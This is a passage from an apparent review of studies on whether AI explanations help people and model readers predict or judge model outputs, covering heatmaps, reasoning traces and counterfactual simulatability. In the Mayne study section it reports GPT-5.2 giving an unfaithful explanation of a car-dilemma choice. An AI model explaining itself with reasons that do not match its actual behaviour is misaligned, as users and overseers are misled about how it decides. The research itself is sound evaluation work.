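Nguyen and colleagues found no significant difference on ImageNet between the heatmap that only marked the main object and the two made from the classifier. On their realistic mix of photographs, people with any of the three heatmaps did 6 to 8 points better than the AI-only rule, and people with confidence alone did 4 points better. The lack of a significant difference between heatmaps casts doubt on computed scores that reward a heatmap for covering the object. Those scores had a correlation of at most 0.22 with how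 often people judged the labels correctly.

The choice of control also matters for written explanations. In the pension study, people with useful explanations clearly did better than the placebo group, but their advantage over the group without explanations was not significant (p = 0.073). They did earn significantly larger accuracy bonuses than both groups. Similarly, in the chess study's test, people with useful explanations did significantly better than the placebo group but not significantly better than the group without explanations. Neither study found that the placebo significantly hurt test performance. Still, comparing only with the placebo would have made the explanations look more clearly useful than the full results do.

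The no-explanation group in the pension study also had solved examples to learn from. After each of the ten practice cases, everyone saw the best claiming ages and the size of their own error. The study therefore measured what the useful explanations, which the researchers had written themselves, added to ten solved examples.

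## Evidence on what people rely on: the predicted label or the explanation

Random heatmaps and irrelevant facts barely changed people's decisions in the age-guessing and fraud experiments. Experiments on what people rely on suggest that they go by the label when it gives them the information they need, for example when a model calls a beagle a pug. When the label isn't enough, explanations do influence people, but they can make both right and wrong answers more convincing.

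### Testing dog classifiers before they go on sale

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. They saw four dogs at a time, each with the model's label and a heatmap, and rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They also gave a reason, choosing one of four prepared answers or writing their own.

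The study used three kinds of heatmap. Gradient maps colour each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would affect the model's output. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many noisy copies of the picture. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black picture to the real one.

Participants saw these heatmaps for a sound classifier of ten breeds and for four faulty cases:

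- Spurious background: the researchers trained the model on pictures in which each breed always had the same background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees.
- Random labels: the researchers trained the model on pictures with randomly assigned breeds.
- Reset layer: the researchers replaced the last layer of the network with random weights.
- Unknown breeds: the model was sound, but the dogs belonged to breeds outside the ten it had learned.

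The median ratings with Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were, in that order, 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model, 2, 2 and 3 for the spurious model, and 1, 2 and 1 for the model trained on random labels. Participants also rejected the model with the reset layer and the model faced with unknown breeds. Their main reason for rejecting these two models and the one trained on random labels was that the predicted labels were wrong. For the spurious model, most people said that the heatmap had not highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people rely primarily on the model's predictions, even when they have heatmaps.

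### Did people really ignore the heatmaps?

The stated reasons are weak evidence for that conclusion, because people often don't know what influenced a judgement. The study also had no group without heatmaps. Its "control" was the sound model, which participants saw with the same heatmaps as the other models, so we can't tell how people would have rated any of the models from the labels alone.

Relying on the labels was also sensible in most of these cases. A model trained on random labels should get only about one dog in ten right, and a classifier trained on ten breeds can't correctly label an eleventh. Participants had just read a short guide to the breeds, so they could notice a row of wrong labels and reject the model without needing a heatmap.

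The spurious model is a better test. The researchers showed it dogs on the same backgrounds as in training, so its labels could be right even though it had learned the wrong thing. People's average ratings of this model, reported in the paper's appendix, depended heavily on the kind of heatmap they saw.

| Heatmap | Sound model | Spurious model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 | 1.53 |
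| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | −0.24 |

With Gradient or SmoothGrad, people rated the sound model at least 1.5 points higher than the spurious one. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the spurious model slightly higher. The kind of heatmap also changed the sound model's rating by about a point, so people can't have been ignoring the heatmaps.

The type of heatmap mattered less when the labels were plainly wrong. It made no significant difference to ratings of the model with the reset layer (p = 0.085) or the model shown unknown breeds (p = 0.109), and only a modest difference for the model trained on random labels. People may check the labels first and turn to the heatmap when the labels look right. That would fit all of these results, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

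The spurious model's lower ratings probably weren't caused by dogs looking odd on artificial backgrounds. Odd pictures should have lowered the ratings with Integrated Gradients too, and they didn't.

Adebayo and colleagues caution that most people know something about dogs, so it is unclear whether they would still rely on the labels in a task where they had no prior knowledge.

### Warning people about spurious signals

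A later study by some of the same researchers, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), included the missing group. It asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend dog classifiers for deployment, again on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers told some participants, but not others, that the model might rely on a spurious signal. The paper describes the participants as practitioners, but 99 of the 200 reported limited or no familiarity with machine learning.

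The possible signals were a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a signal, the researchers added it to pictures of other classes and counted how often the model switched its prediction to the signal's class. They called a model spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10% for every signal.

The control group saw only the model's predictions. The others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

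- SmoothGrad heatmaps.
- TCAV, a concept-based method. Someone chooses a concept, such as a tag, and collects pictures that contain it. The method finds the direction in the network's activations that separates these pictures from others, then measures how sensitive a class's score is to movement in that direction.
- Influential training examples, which are the training pictures that would most change the model's error on a given picture if they had more weight in training.

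| What people saw | No warning: sound model | No warning: spurious model | Warning: sound model | Warning: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The figures are median ratings. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning gave the spurious model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues therefore concluded that only TCAV works, and only when people know what to look for.

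That standard is right for someone who has to stop a bad model from reaching a hospital, but the comparison with the control group is more favourable to explanations. People who saw only predictions recommended the spurious model at least as strongly as the sound one, whether or not they were warned. People with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating one point lower than the sound one in both cases. These explanations seem to have added something that the predictions did not, though too little to make most people reject the spurious model. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so a one-point gap could reflect a much smaller or larger difference in people's ratings.

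The influential examples were real training pictures, yet they made no difference between the two models. This matters for any claim that examples are always a strong rival to generated explanations. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the method can reveal reliance on a tag only if the user starts from a picture that has the tag and notices that the top-ranked training pictures have it too. The study did not include a prediction grid, so it can't show whether pictures sorted by the model's score would have worked better.

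People also had some reason to be cautious about the heatmaps. The researchers measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For dogs with a tag in the picture, SmoothGrad maps scored 0.76 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 when it didn't. If a heatmap highlights the tag either way, a highlighted tag is not good evidence that the model uses it. For the model that relied on the blurred background, the maps scored only 0.30.

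### Information that people may not see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected to this way of measuring heatmaps. In their test with simple shapes, an ideal heatmap scored 1.000 for similarity and pure noise scored 0.965, so small differences on the scale are hard to interpret. The gap between 0.76 and 0.73 is weak evidence by itself.

They instead tested whether a machine could tell spurious models from sound ones by their explanations. For each signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a separate classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on those from the remaining 30 of each. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With heatmaps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second set, it was at least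 98% accurate even for pictures that did not contain the signal and belonged to an unrelated class.

Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain substantial information about spurious signals, but often in a form that people can't perceive. The first claim is well supported, but the claim about perception is their own judgement, since no participants looked at the heatmaps.

The title's suggestion that explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown signals is too generous, because the classifier had a large advantage over any user. It was trained on labelled explanations from 140 models, half of which relied on the signal it later had to detect. An engineer with one model and no such collection can't train a classifier this way. The researchers also didn't try the same test with the models' output scores in place of the explanations, so we don't know how much of the information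 was available only in the explanations.

### Earlier experiments on labels and explanations

Adebayo and colleagues summarise several older experiments that also found that people make good use of labels and limited use of explanations. Lai and Tan (2019) found that people exploit the predicted label when they work with a model to detect deception. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new pictures. Shen and Huang (2020) asked people to guess the labels that a model had wrongly predicted, and their results cast doubt on whether heatmaps help people diagnose errors.

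Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) found that people struggled to find the mistakes of a linear model of house prices even when they could see its coefficients. The coefficients fully and accurately describe how the model works, so people struggled even with a correct explanation, as they did with the oracle heatmaps.

### Persuading people and informing them

Looking at right and wrong answers separately also shows whether an explanation informs people or merely persuades them. Let r be the share of the model's right answers that people accept, w the share of its wrong answers that they accept, and p the share of its answers that are right. People's accuracy is then

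accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w).

If people ignore an explanation, r and w stay the same as when people see only the label. If the explanation persuades them whether or not the model is right, r and w both rise. If it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, the gap between r and w widens.

Suppose an explanation raises r and w by the same amount, d. People's accuracy then changes by d × (2p − 1), where p is the model's accuracy. If d is 10 points, people's accuracy rises by 8 points with a model that is right 90% of the time, stays the same with one that is right half the time, and falls by 4 points with one that is right 30% of the time. An explanation that only makes people follow the model more often, whether it is right or wrong, will therefore look useful in a study of an accurate model. The similar photographs in the dog-breed experiment seem to have helped in roughly this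 way.

Explanations often seem to persuade people even when the AI is wrong. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that people agreed more with an AI's recommendations when it explained them, whether or not the recommendations were correct. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found the same for explanations from language models, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or the explanation contradicted itself.

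### Do reasoning traces create false trust?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of text that language models produce alongside their answers. The researchers wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily check the answer, so they gave high-school graduates hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were right, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement.

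Five groups of 25 people saw a model's answers. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before it answers, and the third saw a summary of the trace instead. The fourth saw text written after each answer that argued for it, and the fifth saw text written after each answer that argued both for and against it.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Accepted answers that were wrong |
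|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust. They report that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. Their figures don't fit this well. False trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. Reasoning traces made people accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones, widening the gap between the two as much as the two-sided arguments did. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points.

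The samples are also too small to rank the displays. Each percentage for right or wrong answers rests on about 100 judgements. If those judgements were independent, the 15-point difference between the gap for reasoning traces and the gap for answers alone would have a standard error of nearly 10 points. Each person made eight judgements, so the true uncertainty could be larger. The study suggests, but doesn't establish, that explanations can help people with problems they can't solve. It is weak evidence that reasoning traces mislead them.

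Two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points, while the benefit of traces came entirely from increased acceptance of right answers. If that reduction held up in a larger study, it would matter more than the increase to someone checking a dose of medicine.

The results also bear on a question the dog study left open, whether people rely on labels only when they know the subject. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might be able to work it out or couldn't solve the problem. With the answer alone, those who said they knew the solution judged correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. With a reasoning trace, the figures were 64% and 59%. We would expect this if explanations most help people who can't check the answer themselves, and perhaps distract those who can. But these subgroups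 are even smaller than the groups in the table.

People's opinions of the traces were a poor guide to their value. When people rated a trace as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they rated the trace as unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. A convincing trace may have made people less critical of the answer. But people rated the traces after judging the answers, so they may also have rated a trace as helpful because they already believed the answer.

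### Explanations of pictures that people can't see

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied people who depend on a model because they can't see the image it was given, as a blind user might. Participants read a question about a hidden picture, the model's answer and its explanation, then judged whether the answer was correct or said they were unsure.

In a supplementary experiment, people judged the answer alone, again after reading the explanation, and a third time after seeing scores for the explanation's quality. With each stage, they were unsure less often and more accurate. This counts against the idea that explanations merely persuade people, but the design has two weaknesses. The same people went through all the stages in a fixed order, so they had had more time to think by each later stage. They also earned bonuses only for the last stage, which gave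 them little reason to try hard before then.

The main experiment used separate groups to measure what quality scores add to an explanation. One score, visual fidelity, measures how much of what the explanation describes is in the picture. GPT-4o turned the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a clock on the building, and then answered them from the picture. The score is the share of questions answered "yes". The other score, contrastiveness, measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer over the alternatives.

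The product of the two scores helped most. On one set of 100 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly, people who saw this product were 11.1 percentage points more accurate than people who saw only the explanation, and their rate of believing wrong answers was 15.4 points lower. Random scores brought no comparable improvement, so merely showing a number does not explain the benefit.

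People did about as well whether the screen called the number a score for visual fidelity, a score for contrastiveness or simply the AI's confidence. Calibration, meaning how closely the scores matched the actual share of correct answers, mattered more. Across the different scores, it accounted for about 60% of the variation in people's accuracy. People apparently used the number as they would use a confidence score, without needing to understand what it measured.

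The experiment had no group that saw the probability the model assigned to its answer, so it doesn't show that the quality scores work better than this ordinary confidence score. For the same model and type of question, He and colleagues found that the model's probability was much better calibrated than the product score, with an average error of 0.046 against 0.164. The product score separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better, with an average difference of 0.320 against 0.252. The model's probability was much less reliable on a set of harder questions, which the experiment with people did not use, so the quality scores may be worth having for hard questions.

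Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in a model but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

### How people turn importance scores into a guess

Accuracy figures show whether an explanation had an effect, but not how people used it. *CoAX* investigated this by asking 20 students to think aloud as they predicted an AI's labels for wines, patches of forest or people's incomes. Each case had five features, such as a wine's alcohol and acidity. There were three displays: one without explanations, one with importance scores, which show how much each feature supported the prediction, and one with attributions, which also show the features that counted against it. Each student used two of the three, in separate sessions.

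When the students had no explanation, they picked out a few features that seemed to matter and ignored the rest. With attributions, they all did roughly the same thing, which was to add up the bars for each label and choose the larger total. Importance scores led to more varied strategies:

- Some focused on the features with the highest scores and tried to remember earlier cases with similar values.
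- Some worked out which label each feature pointed to, then added up the scores on each side.
- Some looked for patterns in the scores themselves and ignored the values. One student guessed the first label whenever a wine's vinegar taint was more important than its alcohol.
- Some gave up on the explanation and returned to the features that had seemed to matter. One had used the importance scores heavily at first but stopped because they sometimes led to wrong guesses.

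The researchers then collected predictions from 335 people online. They wrote a simple mathematical model of each strategy and found which one best matched each person's answers. When people saw importance scores, 37% to 39% of sessions, depending on the subject, best matched the strategy of adding up the scores. Another 22% to 35% matched ignoring the explanation, and 3% to 7% matched looking only at the scores. These percentages exclude the 14% of participants whose answers looked most like random guessing. Each match is estimated from only 18 answers, so it doesn't prove that the person used that strategy.

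People who saw attributions predicted the AI's label significantly better than people who saw no explanations. This doesn't necessarily mean they learned anything about wine or the model. Attributions are designed to show which label the evidence supports, so people can often work out the label by adding up the bars.

The more informative test came after the researchers removed the explanations. On the whole, people who had trained with importance scores or attributions still did significantly better than people who had trained without them, though the significance varied between subjects. Everyone had seen the same number of training cases with the AI's answers, so this is some of the better evidence that people can learn more about a model from explanations than from its outputs alone. However, people with explanations guessed twice on each training case, before and after seeing the explanation,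 while the others guessed once. The extra guess and the extra time with each case could account for part of the advantage.

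## Tests of explanations written by language models, often with other models as the readers

In 2026, several groups tested whether a language model's written explanations of its own answers help a reader predict its other answers. The reader was usually another language model. In one large test, explanations raised the readers' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. When people did a similar task, their accuracy rose by only 2 points, although they became much more confident. In a third study, written explanations of electricity forecasts produced no significant gain in accuracy on any task and made readers worse at noticing corrupted data.

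### Predicting the answer to a changed question

The usual test, known as counterfactual simulatability, has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer. It might read a description of a patient, predict heart disease and give the patient's age as the main reason.
2. The researchers change the question slightly, for example by making the patient younger.
3. A reader predicts the model's answer to the changed question.
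4. The researchers compare the prediction with the model's actual answer.

The fair comparison for a reader who sees an explanation is a reader who sees only the original question and the model's answer, which already give one example of the model's behaviour. If the reader with the explanation does better, the difference is the effect of adding the explanation.

### Explanations removed about a third of the errors

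Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of questions, each with two possible answers. Six of the seven datasets described people such as patients, employees or bank customers. In these datasets, the changed question used another record that differed from the original in at most two features. The seventh dataset contained dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups. Five models served as readers.

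The researchers measured the benefit with the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG. If A is the readers' accuracy, then

NSG = (A(with explanation) − A(without explanation)) / (1 − A(without explanation)).

NSG is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they did not change accuracy, and a negative value means they lowered it.

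For example, readers predicted GPT-5.2's answers correctly 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% of the time with them. The gain was 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG was about 35%. This means readers made about a third fewer errors when they had explanations.

Explanations helped with all 18 models, and the NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. It also varied by subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for the car dilemmas. For the dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B produced an NSG of −30%. GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation for one dilemma. It chose to let the car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it chose to swerve into the men.

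Mayne and colleagues classed 6% to 15% of each model's explanations as "highly misleading" in their main comparison of ten models. An explanation fell into this class if all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing it, even if none of them had been right without it. These percentages therefore show how often explanations failed to help, and probably overstate how often they did harm.

Readers that were more accurate without explanations gained less from them. Qwen3-32B, the least accurate, improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%. Gemini also gained less relative to its room for improvement, with an NSG of 23% compared with 34% for Qwen. More capable readers might gain even less.

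Explanations may also have improved predictions only by making readers more likely to expect the original answer again. Without explanations, readers predicted too many changes. When a model's answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. If at least 65% of the answers stayed the same, this reduction alone would account for Qwen's entire gain. Comparing readers with a rule that always predicts the original answer would help to show whether they also learned the model's reasons from the explanations.

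### Hiding the original answer

Mayne and colleagues also tried a weaker baseline, in which the reader saw only the changed question, without the original question or the model's answer to it. They used this baseline for the six Qwen 3 models with three of the readers. Explanations again appeared to help, but the ranking of the models changed. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the lowest NSG in the main test and the highest with the weaker baseline.

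The researchers attribute this to the unusual behaviour of Qwen3-0.6B, which gave nearly the same answer to every question in a dataset. A reader who knows nothing about the model will tend to predict a sensible answer and be wrong. Seeing one of the model's answers gives the reader a good clue to the rest, even if the explanation is useless.

In the main test, readers predicted this model's answers correctly 65.7% of the time without explanations and 69.5% of the time with them, an NSG of 11%. If the baseline were instead readers who saw only the changed question, and they were right 50% of the time, the gain would be 19.5 points and the NSG would be 39%. But 15.7 of those points would come from seeing the original question and answer, and only 3.8 from the explanation.

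Even the fairer baseline contains only one example of the model's answers. In the six datasets about people, the researchers used only records with at least ten close neighbours, so they could have shown readers the model's answers to several similar cases. That would have tested whether an explanation is more useful than a few more examples.

### Another model's explanation works nearly as well

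Any plausible explanation might help a reader, even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. For Gemma 3, the figures were 35.0% and 33.2%.

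Across the five families, the replacements produced 88% to 95% of the original benefit. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the rest, which was statistically significant in every family, and take it as evidence that models have some private knowledge of their own reasoning. That interpretation is reasonable, but the advantage is small, at roughly one extra correct prediction in 100 for the GPT-5 models. Most of the benefit came from a plausible reason for the answer, which an outsider could write.

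In a different test, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026, *Would this change your answer?*) found no sign that models have private knowledge of their own behaviour. They trained two models on the same kind of data to predict how changes to a prompt would affect both their own behaviour and the other model's. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

### People became more confident but hardly more accurate

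Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave a similar task to 28 university student volunteers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a changed question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the changed question. They then saw the same items with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

Some of the changed questions came from language models. The researchers based the others on pragmatics, the study of how context and wording affect what people take a sentence to mean.

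| How the question changed | Example of a changed question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different assumption | If Dustin Hoffman's Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins, could they replace the pins? | 36% | 40% |
| Added context | Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet? | 76% | 82% |
| Different word | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car? | 76% | 80% |
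| Different quantity | Do some birds fly? | 82% | 84% |
| Written by one of three language models | – | 53% | 53% |
| All questions | – | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain was about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Everyone saw the version without explanations first, so some of either increase could come from seeing the items a second time. The study had no group that saw the items twice without explanations.

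The participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that people could apply to the changed question. When the question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned, people had little basis for a prediction. Some relied on a convincing but irrelevant detail. One person predicted that the model would consider police work dangerous, because its explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

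Hong and Roth also used two language models as readers, and these seemed to benefit far more than people did. Explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for GPT-4.1 and 31 points for GPT-3.5. But the models could decline to make a prediction, which counted as an error, whereas people had to choose yes or no. A model's score was therefore

accuracy = share of questions attempted × accuracy on those questions.

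In one typical condition, explanations raised the share of questions GPT-4.1 attempted from 76.8% to 91.9%, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted from 86.0% to 88.1%. Its overall score rose from 66.0% to 80.9%. Attempting more questions at the original accuracy would have raised the score to 79.0%, which accounts for 13 of the 15 points. Most of the models' apparent gain therefore came from guessing more often, which the human test did not measure.

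The models were also poor substitutes for individual people. GPT-3.5 made the same prediction as the human participant 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% of the time with them. Random yes-or-no answers would match about half the time. GPT-4.1, the better model, agreed with people only about 57% of the time.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, again used a language model as the reader. That model predicted another model's answers better from a simple template containing the most influential sentence than from a fluent rewrite.

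### Written explanations of electricity forecasts

Lukassen and colleagues tested language models that explained another system's output instead of their own. A conventional machine-learning model forecast one French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks' use, the time of year and public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then turned each forecast and its SHAP scores into a short text. SHAP scores show how much each input contributed to the forecast. The same two models served as readers and made 2,730 judgements across five experiments.

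| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change with different inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error after studying five solved weeks, with or without texts | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
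| Recognise a forecast based on corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant. In the placebo experiment, accuracy was 45.8% with a text written for a different week, close to the results with the real text and with no text. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without text, 3.95 with the real text and 3.90 with the placebo. The increase was significant with the real text and just short of significant with the placebo (p = 0.051). This resembles the placebo experiments with people, in which an explanation could seem helpful without improving decisions.

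Judging the forecast's error was a hard test for the texts. A text can explain that the forecast is high because last week's use was high, but this is little help in judging how wrong the forecast will be. The readers did not do well in any condition. The error was "medium" in 29 of the 60 weeks, so always answering "medium" would have been right 48.3% of the time, slightly more often than the readers were in any condition of the placebo experiment.

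In the last task, which produced the most worrying result, the researchers altered the data to make recent electricity use implausibly low in cold weeks and implausibly high in warm ones, then generated new forecasts, SHAP scores and texts. The texts described these forecasts as though nothing were wrong. Readers called 85% of the corrupted forecasts reliable when they had a text, compared with 70% without one. With a text, they also accepted more of the sound forecasts, so the texts seem to have increased their trust in forecasts in general, but this increase was slight compared with the one for corrupted forecasts.

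### Why both results can be right

Mayne and colleagues and Lukassen and colleagues studied different questions, although their results seem to conflict on whether written explanations are useful. In the first study, readers without an explanation had only a question and an answer. In the second, readers without the text usually had the forecast, its inputs, its SHAP scores and often measures of its general accuracy, and the text mostly repeated this information in sentences. The second result suggests that turning SHAP scores into prose adds little for a reader who already has the scores. It doesn't show that an explanation is useless to someone who has only the model's output.

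The result on changed inputs, the task most like Mayne and colleagues' test, is also less negative than it looks. The improvement from 53.3% to 57.9% is an NSG of about 10%, close to the 11% that Mayne and colleagues found for Qwen3-0.6B. They could detect small effects with 7,000 pairs of questions, whereas Lukassen and colleagues had 60 weeks, too few to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

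Explanations may also be less useful when the changes are less orderly than changes in a patient's age or an employee's salary. Karvonen and colleagues collected unexpected behaviours from realistic conversations and tested which edits to the prompt removed them. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts when the code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

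Claude Opus 4.8, acting as the reader, predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None of three tools that describe a model's internal activations improved its predictions over those it made from the conversation alone. One reason may be that the tools often identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Descriptions from the tool that uses ordinary language included a connection of the form "X causes Y" for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

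Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour. These explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained specific predictions that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues also found smaller gains for better readers. Both results suggest that some of the benefit of explanations comes from making up for a reader's weaknesses.

### What a model reader can tell us about people

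Researchers can test thousands of explanations cheaply by using language models as readers. If a model predicts better with an explanation than without one, the explanation probably contains useful information, or at least corrects a bias in that model's predictions. But a person might not notice the same information, understand it or give it the right weight. It is equally hard to draw conclusions about people when predictions don't improve, because the model may already have the information that the explanation would give them.

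Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this last problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They asked language models to predict the labels that smaller text classifiers would assign, such as the profession described in a biography. The classifier had mislabeled half of the test cases, so a language model that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. Yet on several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when they knew only the possible labels, without explanations or examples. They seem to have classified the texts themselves and made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

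Adding explanations, whether concepts, important words or written rationales, changed the predictions little. Three of the four reader models improved slightly, and the fourth did not. The gains were clearest on the difficult task of separating similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance. The readers were small models that did not write out any reasoning first, so larger models might make better use of explanations.

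It is hard to stop a model from answering the question instead of predicting another AI's behaviour. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which also uses NSG, includes a reminder in its prompt that the model should predict and not answer. Poché and colleagues tried a similar instruction and found that it generally lowered the readers' scores.

The researchers also hid the names of the labels, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0" and readers needed the examples and explanations to work out what each label meant. But an explanation could then score well simply by revealing the hidden name. To demonstrate this, they created a dummy explanation that consisted only of the word "surgeon" whenever the classifier had chosen that label. It beat every real concept-based method they tested, although it contained nothing about why the classifier chose that label.

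## Theory: why a model's outputs on examples are hard to beat, and where they fall short

Many explanations summarize a model's outputs, so they can't contain more information than those outputs and may contain much less. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that some of the most popular attribution methods can do no better than guessing at simple questions about a model, even though running the model on a few well-chosen inputs may answer them. A prediction grid has only part of this advantage, because it shows whatever pictures the researchers happened to sample.

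### What an ideal reader would gain

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider someone who has to make a decision, such as a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The doctor sees the patient's data x, the model's prediction ŷ and an explanation z. Let R be the average score of an ideal decision-maker, who knows exactly how all this information relates to the disease and always makes the best choice. Then

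R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ).

The explanation is a function of x and ŷ, so it adds nothing for the ideal doctor, who could work it out from them. By the same reasoning, even the prediction adds nothing if the doctor already has all the data the model used.

Real doctors are not ideal, and an explanation can help them by pointing out something in the data that they would have missed. The equation allows for this, but it implies that any benefit comes from making information easier to use, which only a test on people can measure.

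When Guo and colleagues applied their framework to chest X-rays and patient records, they also calculated how much an ideal decision-maker could learn from the explanation alone. Examples of similar patients were more informative than LIME or SHAP scores, but all of them were far less informative than the patient's full data.

The equation concerns decisions about the world, such as whether a patient is ill. For someone who wants to understand how the model works, an explanation computed from the network's weights could add information, because one input and its output reveal little about that. A method like LIME only runs the model on altered copies of the input, so it can't reveal more than the model's outputs on those copies do.

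### Two models with the same attribution

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers attribution methods with two properties. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have them.

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input x and its average output for a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline. With a single baseline input x′, this means φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′), where φ_j is the attribution of feature j.
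- Linearity: when a model is a sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. If a loan score is one function of income plus another function of age, the attribution for income depends only on the first function.

A simple example with two models shows what these properties leave out. The models are f(t) = t and g(t) = 3t − 2t², where t is the only feature. The baseline is 0 and the input to explain is 1.

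| Value of t | f(t) | g(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 1 (input) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.88 |

Both models go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With only one feature, every method that satisfies completeness must give that feature an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1 for both models. But at the input, f has a slope of 1 and g has a slope of −1, so a loan applicant can't learn from the attribution whether a slightly higher t would help. One query at t = 1.1 gives the answer, since f returns 1.10 and g returns 0.88.

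The attribution correctly shows that the output at 1 is higher than the output at 0 by 1. The mistake is to read it as describing how the output behaves near 1.

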